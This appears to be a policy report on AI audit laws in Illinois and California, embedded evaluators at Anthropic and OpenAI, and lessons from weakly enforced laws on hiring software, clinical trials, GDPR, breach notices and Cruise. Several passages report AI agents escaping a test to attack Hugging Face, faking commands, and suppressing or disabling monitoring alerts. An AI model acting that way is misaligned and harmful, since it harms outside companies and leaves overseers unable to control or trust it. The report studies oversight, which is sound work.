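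CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that the first of these laws creates a public registry of auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may check whether a firm has the internal controls it needs to comply with California law. They may not audit their own work or assign anyone who held a relevant job at the audited firm in the past 12 months. An earlier version would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the firm for a year after the audit. The final law only stops individuals from seeking or accepting one while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could still go easy on a firm in the hope of a job offer soon afterwards.

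The second law, SB 813, requires a state agency to set up, by 2028, a process for recognising expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, which says that no developer has to use one. If someone later sues a developer over harm from its AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records that an early version would have required courts to presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved private body had certified its model, unless the victim proved otherwise. That would have made a certificate very valuable and given developers a strong reason to seek the most lenient body that could issue one.

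None of the three laws contains the main reforms from Gujarat.

| | Gujarat experiment | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 and SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | Researchers, at random | The developer | The developer, if it wants an audit |
| Who pays? | A central fund | The developer | Usually the developer |
| Does pay depend on accuracy? | Yes, in the second year | No | No |
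| Who checks the auditor? | Engineers, who repeat 20% of the readings | Nobody has a duty to | The state may investigate complaints and remove auditors from the registry |
| Who receives the report? | The regulator and the plant | The developer, which publishes a redacted copy and sends it to the state | The developer |

Illinois's ban on paying auditors by result stops the crudest form of corruption. But the law allows a developer to replace its auditor every year without giving a reason, so auditors still have a motive to please developers. The motive may be stronger than in Gujarat, where an auditor who lost one plant could look for work at hundreds of others. Very few companies train frontier models, so an auditor that lost one could lose much of its business. Illinois could fix this fairly easily by assigning auditors itself and paying them from the fees it already charges developers.

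The Illinois audit also covers only the section of the law on safety frameworks, transparency reports, risk summaries and misleading statements. The duty to report critical safety incidents is in a different section, so the auditor must check whether the firm followed its own procedure for identifying incidents but need not check whether it reported them to the state. A vague framework makes the audit easier to pass, since almost any response to an alert would fulfil a promise to "review alerts as appropriate".

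Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The Attorney General also receives the redacted copy, and even an official request gives access only "with redactions". The drafting is unclear, because another clause implies that officials may sometimes hold the full version. If courts read the redaction wording literally, the only official who can sue over most violations might not see the passages that prove one.

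Illinois should copy a rule in California's AB 1405 that requires the auditor's report to describe any important gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. Readers could then tell whether an auditor who found no problems had examined the training runs. However, the report goes to the audited firm, and AB 1405 doesn't require the firm to publish it.

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that these laws create the infrastructure for future audit requirements and that 2027 will be "the year of the AI audit". Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say California needs a stronger supply of evaluators. The field is small. Among the contributors to their own report, one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, a third works for the state office that receives SB 53 reports, and a fourth works at Transluce, which assesses OpenAI's models. Strict conflict-of-interest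 rules may leave very few people qualified to do the audits.

### How much access auditors need

Until recently, most outside evaluators had only black-box access to a model, meaning they could send it requests and study the answers. In 2024, Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more. Auditors with access to a model's weights and internal computations can design stronger attacks on it, retrain it to reveal hidden abilities and investigate why it gave an answer. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

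*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) turns this idea into four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors spend a few weeks with several versions of a model and a limited amount of private information. At the second, they spend months or more and see parts of the model's internal workings, samples of its training and testing logs, records of how the firm uses its computing power, and information about past incidents. They can also test the model with its safeguards removed and interview staff in several departments.

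An audit at the lowest level would probably have missed the trouble at OpenAI, since the signs were in logs and staff discussions. At the second level, auditors would have had a fair chance of finding it, depending on which records they chose. A random sample of 50 transcripts would almost certainly reveal a behavior as common as the faked commands, which investigators found in 7% of the July transcripts. But it would have only one chance in 200 of including something that happens in one transcript out of 10,000. Auditors therefore need to ask staff where the risky work is and use software to search everything else.

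Illinois guarantees auditors access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the firm has published. Since the audit concerns compliance with the law, a developer could argue that the auditor needs its records but not its models. The developer may also require the auditor to work on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. Those limits protect real secrets, but they would seriously hinder an investigation like the one in August, when outsiders needed an AI model to review more than a million messages.

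### Evaluators inside the companies

Developers have since offered some outsiders more access than any American law requires. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same.

Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, a consulting firm. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture may do careful work, but Gujarat gives good reason to worry about an evaluator whose client is also a commercial partner.

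The developers also negotiated over what evaluators could publish. As late as 5 October, OpenAI and Anthropic wanted strict editorial control, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before would control their own conclusions. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI told Reuters that it wasn't seeking approval over full reports and redacted only confidential information.

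The agreement Anthropic announced on 15 October was better than those talks suggested. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that six METR employees now have desks, company equipment and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk staff. They can't see customer data, privileged legal discussions or, generally, the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories that the two sides agreed on in advance. METR may say publicly if it thinks Anthropic has removed too much.

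OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will send a team of six for four months to examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company. The team will look for such attempts in tests and in records of the models' real use inside OpenAI, and check whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind them. Apollo's review is the closest any published plan comes to examining how models behave in ordinary use. Goodfire will study the models' internal computations during training.

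The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but argues that OpenAI has fallen short of Altman's promise of employee-level access, because Apollo has access only to selected models, data and researchers. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. That restriction matters a great deal when staff know about a problem before the company's leaders do, as they did in June. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may still disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

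Audits also depend on employees feeling free to talk to evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, and two of them said they believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says all three broke its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Nobody outside the company can yet tell which account is right, but in either case the dismissals could make other employees more cautious about what they share.

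### New knowledge or certified paperwork?

The investigation by Wijk and colleagues showed that outsiders can learn things the public would not otherwise know, even without legal powers. But they were reconstructing an event the company already knew about. Evaluators who stay for months might notice the next such message board while agents are still using it. In Gujarat, audits recorded violations and also changed how plants behaved, because the plants expected the regulator to learn the truth. Developers might similarly monitor more of their research runs if they knew an outsider would ask about them.

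One of the sceptics' objections is that the team of evaluators is too small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but Krell points out that those examiners work in teams and follow procedures developed over decades. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security disagreed in the same article and hoped the arrangement would become standard in the industry.

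Krell is right about the volume, although six people who choose well can still find a great deal. A more basic objection is that a clean audit may give customers and legislators too much confidence. An Illinois auditor will certify that a developer substantially complied with the law, which mostly means it followed a framework it wrote itself. Many readers will take this to mean the models are safe. No auditor can currently establish that a system is safe when its own developer can't predict its behaviour. Auditors would reduce the danger of false assurance by saying so plainly in every report.

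Independent audits can establish whether the developer watches its systems, keeps honest records and acts on warnings. Most of OpenAI's failures before the July attack were failures to do these things, so a competent, well-timed audit of its practices could have prevented some of them. An annual audit would have fallen between the June alert and the attack only by chance. Embedded evaluators could have followed the alert as it happened, but they work at the developer's invitation, and no law yet requires a developer to keep them.

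## What happened under earlier technology laws that were lightly enforced?

Lawmakers put similar duties on firms in other fields long before they regulated frontier AI. Five such laws cover hiring software, clinical trials, personal data, stolen data and driverless cars. Under each, the authorities punished few breaches or imposed fines that were small for the firms involved. The economics of penalties predicts that firms will then carry out cheap, visible duties and neglect expensive or hidden ones. The record only partly fits that prediction, since many firms neglected cheap duties and one law had some effect even though the authorities imposed almost no penalties.

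### New York City's law on hiring software

Many employers use software to score or rank job applicants. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain kinds of this software to commission an independent audit for racial and gender bias every year, publish a summary and tell applicants about the tool. The audit compares how often the software favours people from each group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 out of 100 men and 40 out of 100 women. The "impact ratio" for women is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. Federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a discriminatory effect, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can comply however low its published ratio is.

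The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other evidence, including a person's judgement. Each employer decides for itself whether its use meets any of these conditions. Two employers could therefore use the same product in slightly different ways, and only one would need an audit.

This discretion makes compliance almost impossible to measure. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit. The other 253 had not necessarily broken the law, because they might not have used such software or might have decided that the law didn't cover it.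 An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether one was due, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". The researchers also wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

Gerchick and colleagues kept searching until November 2024 and found 116 audits in total. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, though more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, according to an industry report. This software often includes some automated screening. Many of these tools may fall outside the law, but the gap is so wide that employers' interpretations of the law's scope probably explain much of it.

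The audits that employers published were mostly favourable. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that *Null Compliance* collected were below 0.8. In interviews for a companion study, people in the auditing industry said that many tools on the market fall below that level, and some said they had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers have a good reason to withhold a bad result, since a rejected applicant could use it in a discrimination lawsuit. Withholding the audit costs at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year, and only if the city notices and acts. A disclosure rule without a standard for the result can therefore leave employers that obey it worse off than those that don't.

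New York City rarely enforced its AI hiring law. The State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the first two years of enforcement and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

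To enforce Local Law 144, New York City's law on hiring software, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints, and it received very few. When the state Comptroller's staff tested the city's hotline, 75% of their calls about hiring software never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm advises employers on the bias audits the law requires, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that an operator told one caller to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. Better call handling would help, but rejected applicants usually can't know that software scored their applications, so few would complain even if every call got through.

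It is also unclear how far the department can investigate without a complaint. *Null Compliance* says the law gives it no power to investigate proactively, while the Comptroller's office concluded that it could enforce the law proactively but rarely did. The department blamed limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. However, it declined to set up a process for finding violations beyond those reported in complaints, or to fully investigate the possible violations the Comptroller's staff had found.

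The law did change some conduct. One employer told the Cornell researchers that it uses such software elsewhere but chose not to use it for jobs in New York City. Nobody knows how many others did the same, or whether applicants there now face less discrimination.

### Results of clinical trials

A drug company that publishes its successful trials and hides its failures can make a treatment look better than it is. Congress responded in 2007 with a law that requires organisations to post the results of many trials on a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, within a year of collecting the main data. A rule in force since January 2017 clarified which trials the law covers. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine an organisation more than $10,000 for each day a trial's results are overdue.

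Researchers can measure compliance with the trial reporting law far better than compliance with the New York law, because sponsors, the organisations responsible for the trials, must register them and record the dates that determine when results are due. A sponsor that appears late only because it entered the wrong date has still broken the law. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, used these records to check every trial they could identify as due.

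| Trials due by 16 September 2019 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reported on time | 1,722 | 40.9% |
| Reported late | 964 | 22.9% |
| Not reported | 1,523 | 36.2% |
| **Total** | **4,209** | **100%** |

The share of results reported on time stopped rising in mid-2018, only months after the first results under the new rule were due. DeVito and colleagues estimated that the FDA could have collected over $4 billion in fines by September 2019, but found no record of any. The FDA told them it aimed for "voluntary compliance with the law without having to resort to legal action".

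Enforcement was weak because the regulator chose not to punish these breaches, even though almost anyone could detect them and prove them from the sponsor's own entries. A public register can make breaches easy to detect without producing widespread compliance.

Sponsors did eventually report results for almost two-thirds of the trials, although the expected penalty was close to zero. Companies had about three times the odds of reporting on time that universities and similar sponsors had, and the sponsors with the most registered trials had about 12 times the odds of those with the fewest. Trials sponsored by the US government had the lowest rate of on-time reporting, at 31.4%. Fear of fines can hardly explain this pattern. DeVito and colleagues suggest that experience and good internal procedures help, which is plausible because reporting is routine for an organisation with staff assigned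 to it.

Companies also submitted many results just before the deadline, but their overdue trials were more likely to stay unreported than those of other sponsors. Some companies may have been withholding unfavorable results. If so, the deadline mainly prompted reporting by sponsors with little to hide, and the law was least effective at getting unfavorable results reported, which was where it was most needed.

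The FDA has become somewhat more active since then. By the spring of 2026 it had sent 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* table of formal notices shows no fine against the eight parties listed, but it shows a response letter for six, so a formal notice seems to get attention even without a fine.

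The campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines asked the FDA to send at least 250 preliminary notices a year and to fine sponsors that still refused to comply (described in the agency's reply, FDA 2024). The agency refused to commit to fines, citing its discretion, but started publishing its preliminary notices, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

On 30 March 2026, the FDA wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials that appeared to lack results. Most of the institutions had never before heard from the agency about their duty to report results, according to TranspariMED (2026), a group that campaigns for trial reporting. Clinical Trials Arena's *FDA cracks down on sponsor and researchers failure to publish trial data* reports that the FDA had found no results for 29.6% of the trials very likely to be covered by this duty. The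 figure was 36.2% in 2019, but the trials were selected differently for the two counts, so the improvement may not be real.

The government can withhold federal grants from universities that fail to report trial results, as McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data* notes. This could matter more to universities than a fine, because a threat to research income would reach managers who might never hear about one late trial.

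### Europe's data protection regulation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, requires organisations to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data, and to keep the data secure. The law allows severe fines for the most serious breaches, up to 4% of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher. Each member state has its own data protection authority. A company that operates across Europe answers mainly to the authority in the country where it has its main European office, which for many American technology companies is Ireland.

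noyb's *Data Protection Day* (2025) reports that an average of 1.3% of cases ended in a fine between 2018 and 2023, based on data protection authorities' own statistics for complaints and for investigations they began themselves. The share was 6.84% in Slovakia, 0.26% in Ireland and 0.03% in the Netherlands. Spain's authority received 15,128 complaints in 2022 and imposed 378 fines, or one for every 40 complaints.

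noyb is a campaign group that brings many of these complaints, and its percentage isn't the chance that a breach leads to a fine. Some complaints are unfounded, and an authority may solve a problem by ordering a company to answer a request or delete data. On the other hand, many breaches never lead to a complaint. The true chance of a fine could therefore be higher or lower than 1.3%.

When the authorities did impose fines, some were very large. All the fines together totalled €4.29 billion over the six years, and Ireland's averaged about €476 million a year even though it rarely imposed them. noyb says its cases led to €1.69 billion of the total. Private groups can't impose fines under the GDPR, but they can bring complaints and keep pressing an authority for years.

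Other authorities can also overrule a lenient one through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings them together and settles their disputes. The Board had adopted 11 binding decisions by late 2023, according to the EDPB (2023) evaluation of the law. noyb's two largest cases against Meta went through the Board before the Irish authority imposed fines of almost €1.6 billion. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a rights group, found that the Board had overturned three-quarters of the Irish authority's decisions in European cases, according to Agence Europe's *GDPR poorly enforced against Big Tech says Irish association*. The group also found that 83% of the cross-border complaints Ireland received ended in an "amicable resolution". The Board was more optimistic in 2023 and thought the existing tools could produce consistent enforcement. Its workload remains heavy. The latest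 EDPB annual report lists 414 new cross-border cases entered in its register in 2025.

Nobody has measured overall compliance with the GDPR, because most uses of personal data happen inside companies. But outsiders can see which other companies' technology a website loads, such as advertising trackers or tools that count visitors. *Privacy and Market Concentration*, by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, examined this technology on more than 27,000 popular websites. One week after the GDPR took effect, the websites were using 15% fewer of these outside vendors for visitors from the EU. By the end of 2018, the overall drop had disappeared.

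Using an outside vendor isn't illegal in itself, so the 15% doesn't measure how many websites stopped breaking the law. In May 2018, websites knew how large the fines could be but not how often the authorities would impose them. The first large fine, €50 million against Google, came from the French authority in January 2019, after vendor use had recovered. Websites may have been cautious at first and relaxed when nothing happened to them. They may also have resumed using vendors once they had sorted out their contracts and consent forms. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that the fall lasted in advertising, the category that regulators scrutinised most, which supports the idea that expected enforcement mattered.

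The law also had the unwelcome side effect of favoring large vendors. Websites were more likely to drop small ones, and the market became about 17% more concentrated in the first week, with Google and Facebook gaining relative to the rest. Website owners worried about a new law may think a well-known vendor is safer, whether or not it handles data better.

In noyb's survey of data protection professionals, 67.4% said that a fine against their own company would influence its decision makers to comply more, and 61.5% said the same of fines against other companies. These are opinions, and noyb wants more fines, but the results agree with the research on pollution, in which a fine against one plant also affected neighbouring plants.

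### Notices about stolen data

California's data-breach notification law took effect in 2003, and every American state had a similar law by 2018. An organisation that discovers the theft of personal data, such as Social Security numbers or bank details, must generally tell the people affected. Most of these laws don't require a notice if the stolen data were encrypted. That exception gives firms a reason to encrypt data, a precaution they fully control, although no firm can guarantee that it will keep thieves out.

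No national register records how often states punish companies for late or missing breach notices. State attorneys general usually enforce the laws, and penalties and priorities differ by state. The penalties have occasionally been severe. In 2016, hackers copied the data of 57 million Uber users and drivers. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 and kept the theft quiet for about a year. In 2018, it agreed to pay $148 million to settle with all 50 states and the District of Columbia. A jury later convicted its former security chief of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a crime.

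Uber knew about the theft, so the authorities could punish the company for hiding it. Many organisations never discover a breach, or discover it only when the police or a bank calls, so nobody knows what share of breaches leads to a notice. The available research instead measures the harm that the laws aim to reduce.

*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, a 2011 paper by Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti, estimated that state disclosure laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by an average of 6.1%. It used identity theft reports that consumers made to the Federal Trade Commission between 2002 and 2009. States adopted their laws at different times, so the paper compared changes in states that had a law with changes in states that did not yet have one.

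The estimate depends on what victims report, and many victims don't report the crime or know how the thief got their details. We also can't tell from it whether firms improved their security or people who received a notice watched their accounts and cancelled their cards. The second explanation would still be a success for the law, but it wouldn't mean that firms had changed.

Data breach notification laws gave firms a reason to improve security that did not depend on a regulator. A company that loses data has to notify the people affected, answer their calls and perhaps pay for credit monitoring, and it may lose business or face lawsuits. If this costs $5 a person, a breach affecting two million people costs $10 million. Obeying the law therefore penalizes the company for the breach, but only if the company finds it, which gives the company an incentive not to look. An AI developer that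 must report incidents has the same incentive.

### Cruise and the loss of its permit

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the night of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which also struck her. The Cruise vehicle stopped, but its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the vehicle began to pull over. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) and seriously injured her.

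Federal and state rules required Cruise to report crashes. Cruise could control what it told the authorities, even though it could not fully control how its car would behave in such an unusual accident. Its early reports to the federal road safety regulator did not mention that the car had dragged a pedestrian. When its staff met officials the next day, they tried to show a video of the crash but did not explain what happened after the car first stopped.

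The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated for Cruise and GM, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before those meetings. It found that internet problems had probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and did not conclude that staff had set out to deceive the regulators. Cruise had observed what its system did but failed to pass the information on.

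California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) learned about the dragging from another agency. On 24 October, 22 days after the crash, it suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the vehicles were unsafe for the public and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide two days later. It then recalled 950 vehicles to correct the software, its chief executive resigned, and it laid off about a quarter of its staff.

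The fines came much later and were small:

| Authority | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | September 2024 | $1.5 million |
| US Department of Justice, for a false report | November 2024 | $500,000 |
| **Total** | | **$2.1 million** |

GM had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise since 2016, so the fines came to about 0.02% of its investment. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the taxi business, citing the time and money needed to expand it and growing competition. The suspension also contributed, because Cruise lost a year in which its rival Waymo kept carrying passengers. The fines were too small to have had a similar effect.

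The DMV could act quickly because it did not have to prove an offence in court first. Cruise needed a DMV permit to run driverless cars on public roads, and the DMV could suspend the permit when it judged the cars unsafe. Suspension was also easier because few people depended on Cruise. San Francisco still had Waymo's driverless taxis and ordinary taxis.

### How the five cases compare with frontier AI

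| Case | Could the firm control compliance? | Could outsiders see a breach? | Could anyone but the regulator act? | Did conduct change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring software in New York City | Yes | Rarely, because employers decide whether the law covers them | Not under this law, though applicants can sue for discrimination under others | Few employers published audits; at least one avoided the software in the city |
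| Clinical trial results | Yes | Yes, on a public register | Researchers could name late sponsors but not penalise them | Partly: 41% of trials reported on time and 64% reported eventually |
| GDPR | Mostly | Sometimes on websites, rarely inside companies | Yes, through complaints and lawsuits | Websites' use of vendors fell by 15% but recovered within months, except in advertising |
| Data-breach notices | The notice, once the firm knew of a theft; the theft only partly | Usually not until the stolen data turned up | Customers could leave and sometimes sue | Identity theft from breaches fell by about 6%, perhaps partly because consumers took care |
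| Cruise | Its reports, but not everything its cars did | The crash, but not all of what followed | The victim could sue | Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide |

Many employers did not post an audit and many sponsors did not upload their results, though neither task required new science. Weak enforcement was enough to make these laws ineffective, and frontier AI adds the problem that firms cannot fully oversee their systems.

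An AI developer has much less room than a New York employer to argue that the law does not apply to it, because the AI laws use thresholds of computing power and revenue. But the developer still has discretion over whether an event counts as a critical safety incident, since California's definition uses phrases such as "materially increased catastrophic risk". As with null compliance in New York, an official who sees no incident report cannot tell whether nothing happened, the developer noticed nothing, or the developer decided that the event didn't qualify.

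Publishing a safety framework is more like reporting a trial. Anyone can see when it is missing, and the firms are large and experienced, like the trial sponsors with the best reporting record. Most frontier developers will therefore probably publish one even if the state never fines anybody. What happens inside the company is harder to check than a trial, because sponsors register trials before the results are known, while SB 53 has no public register of training runs or tests. With one, outsiders could at least ask what happened in a registered test whose results the developer never reported.

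The GDPR's authorities supervise a vast number of organisations, while the European Commission's AI Office deals with relatively few providers of general-purpose models. The AI Act also gives the Commission the enforcement powers over these models, so a developer cannot benefit from a lenient or overworked authority in one member state. The websites' brief retreat suggests that the AI Office's first decisions will be especially important, because developers have little experience of how it uses its power to fine and may relax, as the websites seem to have done, if it issues no fines.

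A breach notice goes to the person whose data was stolen, who can then respond. Under SB 53, a developer reports a qualifying incident to a state office but has no duty to tell the company whose systems its agents entered. A duty to warn the victim could have some of the effect of a breach notice even if the state imposed no fine. It would work less well where an agent escaped from a test and harmed nobody, because there would be no victim to complain, change passwords or sue.

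Cruise is the closest parallel to a frontier developer, because its system did something its engineers had not foreseen and the company's first reports were incomplete. But the crash happened on a public street, with an injured woman and emergency workers at the scene, so the authorities knew immediately that they had something to investigate. An agent's break-in may leave only logs, most of them on the developer's own machines. California could also suspend Cruise's permit to operate, but it requires no comparable permit to train or test a frontier model.

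## What did authorities do after AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026?

No authority had issued a permit that it could suspend when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so officials had to use questions, subpoenas and lawsuits. The European Commission asked developers for information, and the US Federal Trade Commission investigated several of them. California went furthest by suing OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which are much older than SB 53 and don't mention AI.

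### An earlier complaint under SB 53

SB 53 had faced its first public test five months before the attack, after OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex in early February. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework, meaning it could help people do significant damage by hacking. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so such a release would have broken state law.

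The safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring them for any model with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when this risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had given this interpretation in the safety report it published with the model, and it conceded that the framework was ambiguous. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and saw no ambiguity.

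Even if OpenAI's interpretation was right, someone would still have to establish that the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. To win a case, the Attorney General might have had to prove that the model had long-range autonomy, which OpenAI could not definitively measure.

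The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before it released the model. This is its best argument, because it doesn't depend on what the model could do. SB 53 lets a firm rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and explains the change. If a firm can instead interpret an ambiguous rule in its own favour when it releases a product, the duty to follow the framework restrains it very little.

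The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would not confirm or deny an investigation. Other developers therefore couldn't tell whether the state had cleared OpenAI, was still investigating or had ignored the complaint. If the state had publicly explained its decision, even a decision not to sue, they would have learned how closely they had to follow their frameworks.

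### The European Commission asks questions

The European Commission had stronger powers than California, and its power to fine developers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August, three weeks after the attack. Developers first briefed the Commission voluntarily, and it then issued requests for information. By November it had further questions. According to Uuk's newsletter on the AI Act, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

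A firm that gives a voluntary briefing chooses what to discuss. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, a formal request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn the firm of the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The threat of a fine gives a developer a reason to check its logs before replying, so a request can make it look for problems it would not otherwise have investigated.

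The question about monitoring is useful because developers depend heavily on reading what their models write. A developer might truthfully answer that it doesn't know how long this method will keep working. That answer would not in itself break the law, but it would give the Commission a reason to evaluate the model or ask the developer for other safeguards. It would also prevent the developer from later claiming that nobody had foreseen the problem.

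### Does the EU's research exemption cover the attack?

The AI Act may not apply to most of what happened in July, because most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had not released. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out research models until they go on the market, and Article 2 excludes research, testing and development on a model before its release. OpenAI could argue that both provisions exempt it.

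The exemption exists because researchers need to try things that may fail, and regulating every experiment as a product would burden work that never reaches the public. Developers also learn about dangerous abilities by testing models with reduced safeguards, and regulators want them to do this before release.

However, the Commission could investigate the test through GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack. Sol was already on the market, and the duties in Article 55 extend to risks from such a model's development. But Sol ran only about 60 of the 1,200 agents on the message board. The Commission could also argue that OpenAI used the research model to develop later products, so the experiments were part of commercial development. This argument is weaker because the exemption expressly covers development before release.

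Article 2 doesn't exempt "testing in real world conditions", but this exception fits OpenAI's case poorly. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. That describes a planned trial, such as a hospital trying out diagnostic software on patients. OpenAI's agents did reach the real world when they attacked a company over the internet, but they had escaped from a test that OpenAI planned to run in a laboratory.

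The most natural reading of the AI Act covers Sol's part in the attack but probably not the research model's. If the Commission or a court agrees, the Act will be weakest when a developer has the least control over a model, before release and with its safeguards reduced. Legislators could keep the exemption for ordinary research but withdraw it for agents above a certain level of capability that have any possible route to the internet. Until they do, European officials may have to ask about an unreleased model through the products a firm already sells.

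### California goes to court

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* dates a subpoena to October. Both dates may be right, because the state's complaint refers to more than one subpoena.

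The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants and allows for up to 100 more. The state alleges that OpenAI knew its models could be destructive and deceptive, and deliberately removed protections from them during experiments. It also alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran these experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. No court has ruled on these allegations.

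The complaint also covers incidents after July. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta cites OpenAI's report in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. He also cites OpenAI research, published about a month later, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. If OpenAI's own findings can help the state sue it, its lawyers may want it to publish less, even though the public would not know about the problem without those findings.

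OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, objected that the state had singled out one company for a problem that all the major developers have found. He told the Associated Press that since July the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework to identify when agents depart from its instructions or goals. He called this "an extensive and transparent effort" in a statement to CBS News, quoted in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

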